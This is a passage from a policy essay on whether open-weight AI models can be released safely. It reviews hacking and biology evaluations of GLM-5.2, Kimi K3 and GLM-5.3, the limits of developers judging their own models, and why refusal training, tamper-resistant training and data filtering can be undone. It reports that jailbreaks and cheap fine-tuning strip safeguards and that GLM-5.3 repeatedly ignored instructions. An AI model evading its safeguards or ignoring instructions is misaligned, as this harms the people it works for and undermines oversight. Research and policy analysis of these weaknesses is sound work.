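GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models at answering science questions but fell well behind them at hacking and programming. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI rated its general ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

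Whether GLM-5.2 refused a hacking request depended on how CAISI phrased it. The model refused most of a set of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. But it never refused when CAISI simply asked it to build attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

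These results describe an attacker who only types requests. CAISI switched off the American models' external filters for the ability tests but left every model's trained refusals in place. It therefore presents its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Leaving the refusals in place probably made little difference to the hacking scores, since GLM-5.2 did not refuse such tasks. In biology, an attacker could get more out of the model by removing its refusals, but CAISI did not measure how much more.

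UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot AI's promised deadline for releasing the weights. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

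K3 completed AISI's simulated network once, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded from that run that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the same network, the best of them in seven runs out of ten. The two institutes called their results preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted K3, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

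TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot AI then published the weights. K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and got six steps further, on average, into the simulated network. It gave attackers nothing new compared with the best American models without their filters. The fairest comparison with closed models would be with those same models as the public can use them, with the filters on, but the joint assessment did not include it. The assessment also did not estimate how much hacking was already going on or how well likely victims could defend themselves. Like the assessment of GLM-5.2, it provides evidence for the fourth of Kapoor and colleagues' steps but not for most of the others.

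### From a test score to real harm

A score depends partly on how hard the testers try to get the best from a model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without instructions that Z.ai had supplied. On ExploitBench, the same model scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24.4% in the joint one. Differences this size hardly matter when one model scores twice as high as another, but they could decide whether a model meets a rule that allows an increase of one or two points.

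People who have a model's weights can also improve it long after the test by giving it better tools, letting several copies share a task, or training it further. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and acknowledged that more elaborate ones might have raised gpt-oss's scores. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench two months later, although both have the same base model. That base model could therefore support a much higher score than GLM-5.2's, and other models may be easier to improve at hacking than gpt-oss, which OpenAI tried and failed to improve.

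Most tests examine one model at a time, but an attacker can use several. Someone might ask a strong closed model for the parts of a task that look harmless and leave the rest to an open-weight model that won't refuse. Williams and colleagues point out that two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either alone. A model that adds little danger when tested alone could still supply the one part that attackers lack.

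All these omissions make a model look less dangerous than it is. Inferring real-world danger from test results often has the opposite effect. AISI's simulated network has no defenders and was designed with a way through. In biology, a correct answer does not give anyone materials or practical skill. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which access to a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Those models were much weaker than today's, but carrying out an attack still takes more than information.

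The danger that a release adds also depends on defences outside the model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* lists social media companies that moderate content, security firms that repair flaws, and suppliers that control the ingredients of dangerous weapons. These defences protect some countries and some victims better than others, so the same release may add very little risk for a large bank and a lot for a small hospital with old computers.

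A developer could correct its estimates by studying what happened after each release, but Casper and colleagues observe that it is hard to track where open-weight models spread and how people use them. If there are no known attacks, the estimate may have been right, or attacks may have happened that nobody traced to the model.

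## Whether developers can be relied on to judge their own models

The company that estimates the danger of publishing a model is usually the one that wants to publish it. Its staff choose the tests, run them, decide what result would be too dangerous, and upload the weights. Outsiders often get to test a model only after its weights are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

### The case for trusting developers

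The people who trained a model know it best because they chose its data and training tasks and can compare versions saved during training. They may therefore notice a dangerous skill while it is still developing. Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3, writing on the model's Hugging Face page that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company expanded the last phase of training. Outside testers who receive only the finished weights don't see any of this history.

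Developers can also test a model before they release its weights, which can't be undone, and they have the resources to run tests that few outsiders could. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible, which took expert staff and a great deal of computing power.

A developer also risks lawsuits, lost customers and harsh new laws if people trace a massacre to its model. CAISI notes that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its stock-market listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, although its 2025 revenue was $105 million. The July value was about 600 times that revenue, so nearly all of the value depends on what investors expect the company to do later, and a disaster could wipe it out.

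Some developers have delayed or restricted the release of a model when no law required it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, and Anthropic gave up sales in April 2026 by restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Developers can also be too cautious, as OpenAI probably was with GPT-2. When it published the largest version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

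These arguments are stronger for trusting developers to judge what a model can do than for trusting them to judge the harm it will cause. Developers learn a model's abilities by training it, but that teaches them little about how many criminals will use it or how well a hospital in another country can defend itself. A developer also bears only part of any damage, and none if nobody can trace the damage to the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would earn a company $50 million and has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million. If courts and customers would make the company bear a tenth of it, the company expects to lose $10 million and gain $50 million, so it releases the model. The world is worse off unless the release brings the public at least $50 million in other benefits.

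### Promises to stop when models become dangerous

OpenAI's founders expected from the start that they would one day stop sharing. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the company's launch, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman about Scott Alexander's essay against open AI. He agreed with the essay that if AI improved very suddenly and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had a lot of hardware. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. His message also said that sharing everything was the right strategy, at least in the short term, because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied to it with "Yup".

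The public learned of this exchange only in March 2024, when OpenAI published it in response to a lawsuit from Musk. OpenAI had already made a similar point publicly in its April 2018 charter, which warned that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. But when Sutskever explained to *The Verge* in March 2023 why OpenAI was keeping the details of GPT-4 secret, he said competition was the more important reason then and safety would matter more later. He also said the company had been wrong to share its work so freely. OpenAI thus became less open largely for business reasons, although a founder had predicted in 2016 that it would do so for safety, and outsiders could not have told from its publications which reason was behind the change.

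Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's CEO, publicly reserved the same right. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he leaned towards publishing Meta's models but had not committed to releasing everything. He said Meta would withhold a model if its abilities changed in kind and releasing it seemed irresponsible. That July, his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* argued that open models would be safer than the alternatives. If everyone had models of a similar generation, he wrote, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check, much as Altman had hoped in 2015. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

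Between those two essays, in February 2025, Meta turned the general promise into a written policy, its Frontier AI Framework. The framework describes a few catastrophes that a model might help cause, such as a fully automated attack on a company network protected by best security practices, or the spread of known biological or chemical weapons to people with little or moderate skill. Meta works out the steps by which each could happen, which it calls threat scenarios, and places a model at one of three levels.

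| Level | What the model would add | What Meta says it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable someone to carry out a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts |
| High | It would help significantly with a threat scenario but not enable anyone to complete it | Keep the model unreleased and try to reduce the risk |
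| Moderate | It would give no significant help | Release it, with suitable precautions |

Under this policy, Meta is supposed to withhold a model well before it can cause a catastrophe by itself. But Meta's own managers decide what counts as "significant", and the policy gives no number for it. The highest level also depends on what other companies release, because the policy uses the word "uniquely". A model that would have been critical in 2025 might no longer be critical once a rival has published one that can do the same, so the threshold can rise with each release.

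Since then, Meta has kept Muse Spark closed at first but published the weights of the much smaller Muse Glimmer and, in October 2026, those of Muse Spark Open, with conditions attached. As with its earlier models, it did not publish the training data. When Meta withholds a model, it is unclear, as with GPT-4, whether the model has reached a danger threshold or Meta prefers to sell access to it.

### Why the most optimistic developer decides

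Even if every developer were honest, well informed and concerned only for the public good, there would still be a problem, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences, or it might help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and makes the discovery public by mentioning it at a conference.

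The curse arises when any one member of a group can act for all of them. Each member estimates the act's net benefit, and some estimates are too high. The act goes ahead if even one member thinks it would do more good than harm, so the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone acts by mistake. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

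Publishing weights fits this description closely, because one release is enough to put an ability in everyone's hands. Suppose seven developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

If publication needed the agreement of at least four of the seven, the probability would be only about 0.3%, even though the developers would be no better at judging their models. If any one of them could publish alone, each would have to cut its own chance of a mistake from 10% to about 1.5% to bring the probability down to 10%.

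Developers use many of the same public tests and read the same research, so their mistakes are correlated. Suppose that in some share of cases all seven rely on the same evidence and so are all right or all wrong, while each still has a 10% chance of error.

| Share of cases in which all seven judge alike | At least one publishes | A majority would publish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 0.3% |
| Half | 31% | 5% |
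| All | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, because seven developers who always agree are in effect one developer. But shared errors also remove most of the benefit of a vote. If a standard test misses a dangerous skill, every developer that relies on it will make the same mistake, and requiring a majority won't help. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who uses different tests.

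Requiring unanimity can also block safe models. If each of the seven developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe and useful model dangerous, the rule will block it 52% of the time. If any one of them can publish, the public will almost certainly get it. People who think excessive caution is the more common mistake can therefore defend the present arrangement. However, a mistaken release is irreversible, unlike a mistaken refusal, which a developer can correct later by publishing the model.

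Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest several remedies for people in this position. They can share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. Anyone who wants to act while the others hold back can take into account that they have probably overestimated the benefits. Or they can all defer to a vote or to a body that decides for everyone. The second remedy would be hard for a company to follow, because its staff would have to treat their rivals' restraint as evidence that they were wrong, when they could as easily see it as a chance to get ahead.

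A company that sells access to a closed model would keep its weights private even if it thought them harmless, so its refusal to publish is little evidence of danger. Restraint would be more informative from developers that usually publish their weights, such as Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. If one of them withheld a model that it had strong commercial reasons to release, the others would have some reason to suspect that the model was dangerous.

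### Money on both sides

Developers of closed models stand to gain from rules against open ones. On an index of AI ability cited in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 60 points for $0.68 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 for $2.34. A rule that kept models like GLM-5.3 private would protect Anthropic from a competitor that does nearly as well for less than a third of the price.

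Andrew Ng, who runs an AI education company, makes the charge most bluntly. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Ng (2026) writes that a meaningful part of the work on AI safety now aims at "stoking fears to pursue regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they were supposed to restrain. Ng argues that the makers of closed models lobbied harder against open-weight models as these caught up in the summer of 2026. Ng would rather hold people responsible for how they use AI than try to make the AI itself safe, and compares it to a hammer, which can be made only so safe. The comparison works for weak models, but less well for models that can find their own targets or when the person responsible is anonymous.

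Publishers of open weights have interests too. In the 2024 essay, Zuckerberg explained that Meta could afford to publish because selling access to models was not its business. A Chinese company may publish to win foreign customers who would hesitate to send it their data. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says leading Chinese developers run heavy losses, with help from state funds and subsidised computing, while charging prices that American companies struggle to match. It adds that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. On this account, the developers publish openly to gain a market that they will charge for later. The committees have a reason to describe it this way because they want to promote American models, but a company that loses money on each release must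 expect to gain something from it.

Calling a model dangerous can even help to sell it. Anthropic drew a great deal of attention to Mythos Preview by calling it too dangerous for general release, and Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, from the first day. A developer's warnings are therefore hard to interpret, because they may be sincere and still serve as advertising. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai's shares nevertheless fell by 3.6% on the day of the announcement.

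Some people who see the conflict of interest still believe the warnings. In *a year to fix security*, which calls for faster repairs, the programmer jyn says that Anthropic has a financial motive for telling people to avoid open models but is right in the case of GLM-5.3.

### What a promise is worth under competition

A company's safety promise protects the public only if the company keeps it even when doing so hurts its business. In 2023 Anthropic published a safety policy under which it would pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities, regardless of what its rivals did. In February 2026 it replaced this unilateral commitment with public goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would help nobody if Anthropic's competitors were racing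 ahead.

Kaplan's argument has some force. One company's pause would not stop the others, just as one developer's refusal to publish does not stop an ability from spreading. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. The main change since then was that the models had become more capable, which brought the promise closer to requiring a pause. OpenAI dealt with the same problem in advance by writing an exception for rivals' conduct into its policy.

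Neither company publishes the weights of its best models, so these changes concern training and hosted release. They matter for open weights because a company that publishes its weights faces the same pressure, and critics cannot persuade it to restore a safeguard after publication.

Written promises still do some good, because they make a company's decisions easier to criticise. Journalists, employees and investors can hold Meta to its framework, and a company that drops a commitment has to explain why. But the promises don't make it any harder for a company to take those decisions.

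### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the best-documented case of a developer judging its own open-weight model. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing security checks and strengthening the safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open models.

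Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, adding data and practice environments that rewarded it for finding them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The same training improved the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks by more than Z.ai intended. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks within six hours on ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises that OpenAI's models had been attempting before the July break-in. GLM-5.2 had completed 39, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 247. So Z.ai saw the skill early, as advocates of trusting developers would expect, but only after its training had produced more of it than intended.

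Before the announcement, outsiders helped Z.ai test how well the model found flaws in real software. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and said it would widen the group gradually. These partners were qualified to judge the model, but Z.ai chose them and kept the decision to publish.

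Z.ai said it would screen risky requests, monitor what the model was doing, and train it to refuse malicious tasks. It would also reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, under a "trusted access" programme. Only the refusal training would carry over to downloaded copies of the model. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

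By early September the weights were on Hugging Face, which counted 410,074 downloads in the previous month. That figure overstates the number of people, since automated systems download the same files repeatedly. Other developers had already posted 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. Z.ai's page gave the model's scores on about 15 tests of ability, including three of hacking, but no results from the safety evaluation that had caused the delay.

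### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". Anthropic published its own on 29 September. The blogger and open-model enthusiast Vonk (2026) compares the two in *Open weights, no brakes*. The table adds Z.ai's own figures.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | ExploitBench, with credit for partial success | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
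| CAISI | ExploitBench, with credit for partial success | 61.1% | Best American model: 100% |
| Z.ai | ExploitGym, six hours | 15% | Mythos 5: 28% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best American model: 44.4% |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete attacks only | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of open-source programs | 4 of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6 of 100 |

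CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models in overall hacking ability. Anthropic stressed how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview. These findings are consistent, because Mythos Preview dates from April and CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best models available in September. The score differences in Anthropic's two tests are small enough to be chance. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on the second test, which Anthropic took as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold.

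Outside tests largely support Z.ai's own figures. CAISI, using different settings, scored the model higher than Z.ai did on one test and lower on the other. Z.ai also reported that its model was worse than Mythos 5 at building attacks. There is no sign that it hid or understated the danger to make publication easier. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute tested the model in October and also found it more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attacks, the ratio Z.ai had announced.

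The safeguards did much worse. Fasano and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers, got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques in simulated tests. The same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. That comparison partly measures whether a model is open, because a customer who can only send requests to a hosted model can't use some of the techniques. But even the least effective technique, which a customer could also try on Claude, worked in most attempts on GLM-5.3. So Z.ai's refusal training was both removable and weak by the standard of closed models.

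GLM-5.3's safeguards were also cheap to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that it cost a few thousand dollars of computing. In Anthropic's tests, the model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and 2 to 12% afterwards, with no loss of ability on science questions. Vonk reports that altered versions were online within days of the release.

Anthropic's researchers also tried GLM-5.3 on real software in an isolated setting. Over a day, with less than an hour of one researcher's attention, the model found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. One catastrophe in Meta's framework is a model finding and reliably exploiting serious unknown flaws in popular, well-protected software before defenders can repair them. A single success in one browser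 falls short of that, but a company applying the framework honestly could hardly have called this model's help insignificant.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk points out that such a request can be both sincere and convenient. Vonk also notes that Anthropic left out Z.ai's two-week wait when it wrote that the model came "without meaningful safeguards". Still, CAISI agreed with Anthropic about the model's rank. The US government, which runs CAISI, is not neutral about Chinese AI either, but CAISI, Anthropic and the Japanese institute all found the large increase in ability that Z.ai itself had reported. The finding that depends most on Anthropic alone is how often the safeguards failed, though CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), had given the same general warning about open-weight models in July.

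In October, the security firm Irregular found a different fault: GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests separate from the firm's simulated attacks, according to AsiaOne. Z.ai's stated precautions had mostly concerned malicious users, but a well-meaning user who gives the model a long task on a company network would also want to know about this fault.

### What the two weeks achieved

The delay gave Z.ai's partners a head start that was short compared with both the time repairs take and the four to seven months by which AISI found open-weight models trailing closed ones. If a partner had found a serious flaw on the day of the announcement and the maintainers had repaired it in two weeks, Anthropic's figure for the average, the repair would have appeared at about the same time as the weights. If organisations then took the median of 87 days that Moody's gives to install it, half would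 still not have done so in late November.

Z.ai also used the time to strengthen safeguards, but this seems to have done very little to stop anyone determined to get around them. It may have put off casual users who gave up at the first refusal. The work was also of some use on Z.ai's own service, where the screening and monitoring applied as well.

The delay also did not cover a smaller model in the same family, so the public still got a model that could build a working attack. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai had already published the weights of this model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, while the main model's weights were still due. Anthropic later got Flash to turn a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. Vonk notes that the run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

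The announcement may have done more good than the evaluation. Z.ai announced the model and its scores before anyone could download the weights. Three days later, OpenAI's president linked to the launch page in his warning to security teams. A developer that uploaded the same weights without notice would have given defenders no time to prepare.

The delay is much less convincing as a test of whether to publish. Z.ai set an approximate release date before it had finished the checks, and has not said what result would have made it miss that date. Perhaps it would have stopped if the partners had found something much worse. But the most serious findings of September were that the model could build complete attacks and that its refusals were easy to remove, and Z.ai largely knew or could have predicted both in August. It published because it wanted defenders everywhere to have such tools. More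 testing would not have settled whether to publish, because that depends on whose safety counts for more and who would be harmed by a mistake.

By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence that Anthropic's warning was too strong, but a month is a short time, and attacks with a privately run model are hard to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in late September and early October using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are correct, criminals were already doing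 serious damage with another company's open weights.

If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 to itself, the public would still have had a similar model by 4 November, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Z.ai acting alone would therefore have given defenders about two months, four times as long as the actual delay and time for many more repairs. But Z.ai would have borne the whole commercial cost, and Moonshot AI would have decided when the delay ended.

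## Which safeguards still work after the weights are published

A developer's filters, monitoring and account bans don't apply to someone who runs a private copy of its model. Any protection against that person has to come from what the weights contain or what the developer kept out of them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for testing open-weight models with their safeguards removed, concludes that there are few ways to defend such models and many ways to make them unsafe.

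### Refusal training

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a harmful request but leaves in place most of the knowledge it would need to comply. Undoing the training is therefore cheap, because nobody has to teach the model anything new. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. The price has not risen much for newer models. The newsletter article *Kimi K2.5* reports that a tester spent under $500 and about ten hours on Moonshot AI's K2.5, and cut its refusals from 100% to 5% while preserving its main abilities.

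The result holds across model families. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. It scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, and counted only versions that kept at least nine-tenths of their score on a test of general knowledge. Every model reached at least 0.74. Most had eight billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were just as easy to alter.

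Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one that somebody else has altered. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, explains the practice, which is called "abliteration". In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues found that hundreds of altered versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss had appeared since its release.

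Honest users can also remove refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless material made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A company that trains a model on its own documents may thus make it less careful without noticing. Refusal training is still worth having for the many people who use a model as it comes, and it may stop an impulsive request, but it doesn't stop anyone who can spend a few hundred dollars or use a search engine.

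### Training that resists tampering

Researchers hoped to fix this by making the safeguards hard to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues proposed a method called TAR. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. A second part of the training preserves the model's ordinary abilities. They tested the result against up to 26 attacks and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.

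Another proposal from that year, RepNoise, was designed to turn the model's internal representation of harmful material into random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after an attacker trained it on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Neither claim held up well. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the RepNoise test five times with the same model, code, data and settings, but put the training examples in random order. This random variation could be enough to make the defence fail, and the same was true of TAR. Other small changes, such as using different software for the same attack, also altered the results drastically. An attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so a defence that fails in one run out of five does not protect the model.

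Qi and colleagues suggest describing such defences the way safe makers describe safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for fifteen minutes. It does not cover better tools or longer attempts. A developer could likewise state which attacks a safeguard has withstood, and for how long, without calling it durable in general.

Newer defences have done little better. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them, including TAR, to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. A version of TAR published by its developers lowered the worst harmfulness score after an attack by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

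The defences did help against a weaker attack, with few training steps and only 2% harmful examples. One of them, Booster, cut the harmful score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned it for that attack. This may be useful to a company whose training data accidentally includes some harmful material. Against a deliberate attacker, Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have confirmed defences lasting at most several hundred training steps, although the inventors of these methods often report thousands.

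### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A more promising approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all the text, and for the others they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

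The filter had two stages. A program searched each document for words from a list of suspect terms. If it found at least two, it passed the document to a small language model, which judged whether the document was about a dangerous subject. Screening took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and threw out every document the word list had caught, including many harmless ones. This removed about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the text for a final training phase.

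O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on facts related to biological weapons but safe to publish. A model could have scored 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version that did not show the choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance.

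The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The filtering withstood 10,000 training steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, whereas it quickly undid an older safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's processing of harmful subjects.

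O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did as well as the ordinary one on common sense, reading and general knowledge, including school and college biology. But they left virology and medical genetics out of that comparison because those subjects overlap with what they had removed. A virologist would presumably find a filtered model much less useful, a drawback that general tests don't show.

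Filtering also protects less if the user can supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a summary of a scientific paper containing the answer to each one, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either alone. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

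This weakness may be less serious than it looks, because someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. But a model can read faster than a person and explain what it reads. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than beginners at searching for technical answers, so a model that knows nothing about a subject may also be bad at searching for information on it. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this in large models.

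### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The 10,000 steps are a weaker barrier than they sound, because they took only 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Hyperstack charged $2 per chip-hour to rent H100s in July 2026. At that rate the run would cost about $70, though H200s might cost somewhat more. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. Casper and colleagues say such an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

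Training text is probably harder to get than computing power. The 24,453 documents that O'Brien and colleagues used were designed to be fairly harmless and came from a project that cost more than $200,000, including its test questions. The researchers think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something comparable. Genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble. They admit that nobody knows how good the text has to be for the training to work.

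If this is right, filtering stops people who lack expertise from getting a model's help with biology, and they might gain the most from it. An experienced laboratory could put the knowledge back into the model, but it also needs the model less.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues used models that were weak even for their size, and tested them only with multiple-choice questions. A far more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false information about biological threats. This worked no better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject.

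### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering takes an ability away from everyone, including the vaccine researchers who need it. To serve them too, a developer would have to train a second model on the complete data, which is extremely expensive for a leading model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a study from AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to get both versions from one training run.

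A method called GRAM adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, for instance, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared core learns from them only part of the time. When the model trains on ordinary text, the core learns, sometimes with a random module switched on so that it works with or without one. Specialised knowledge therefore collects in the modules. The developer can then delete the virology module and publish the rest, while keeping the complete model for vetted laboratories.

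The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They scored the model on each subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would have given the same skill at predicting text, so a score of 1 means no skill is missing. When all the data was correctly labelled, GRAM removed subjects about as well as filtering did, kept the others nearly intact, and used a fifth of the computing needed to train five separate filtered models.

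When the researchers hid half of the labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, where lower is better. Under filtering, the whole model learns from any unlabelled virology paper, but under GRAM much of that learning still seems to go to the virology module. This matters because no developer can label trillions of tokens without mistakes. A score of 0.60 is far from zero, partly because a model that has read no virology still knows English and general science.

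Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that both filtering and GRAM removed subjects more thoroughly from larger models. That is encouraging, though the leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than the ones they tested. Their attack was also mild. They retrained each model on about half a million tokens of the missing subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect that more data would restore part of the knowledge. They also don't know how the later training that turns a model into an assistant would affect the separation.

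With this method, the developer has to keep the withheld modules secret. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model had about 49 million parameters, which would fit in a file of roughly 100 megabytes. Switching a module back on restores the ability, so if that file leaked, everyone who had downloaded the rest of the model could undo the safeguard. Filtering the training data avoids this risk because it doesn't produce a separate file that restores the ability.

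Dario Amodei mentioned this research in Anthropic's reply during the July 2026 argument over open weights, as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. It is the most practical idea so far for a company that wants to publish a model and still sell the dangerous abilities to vetted customers.

### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

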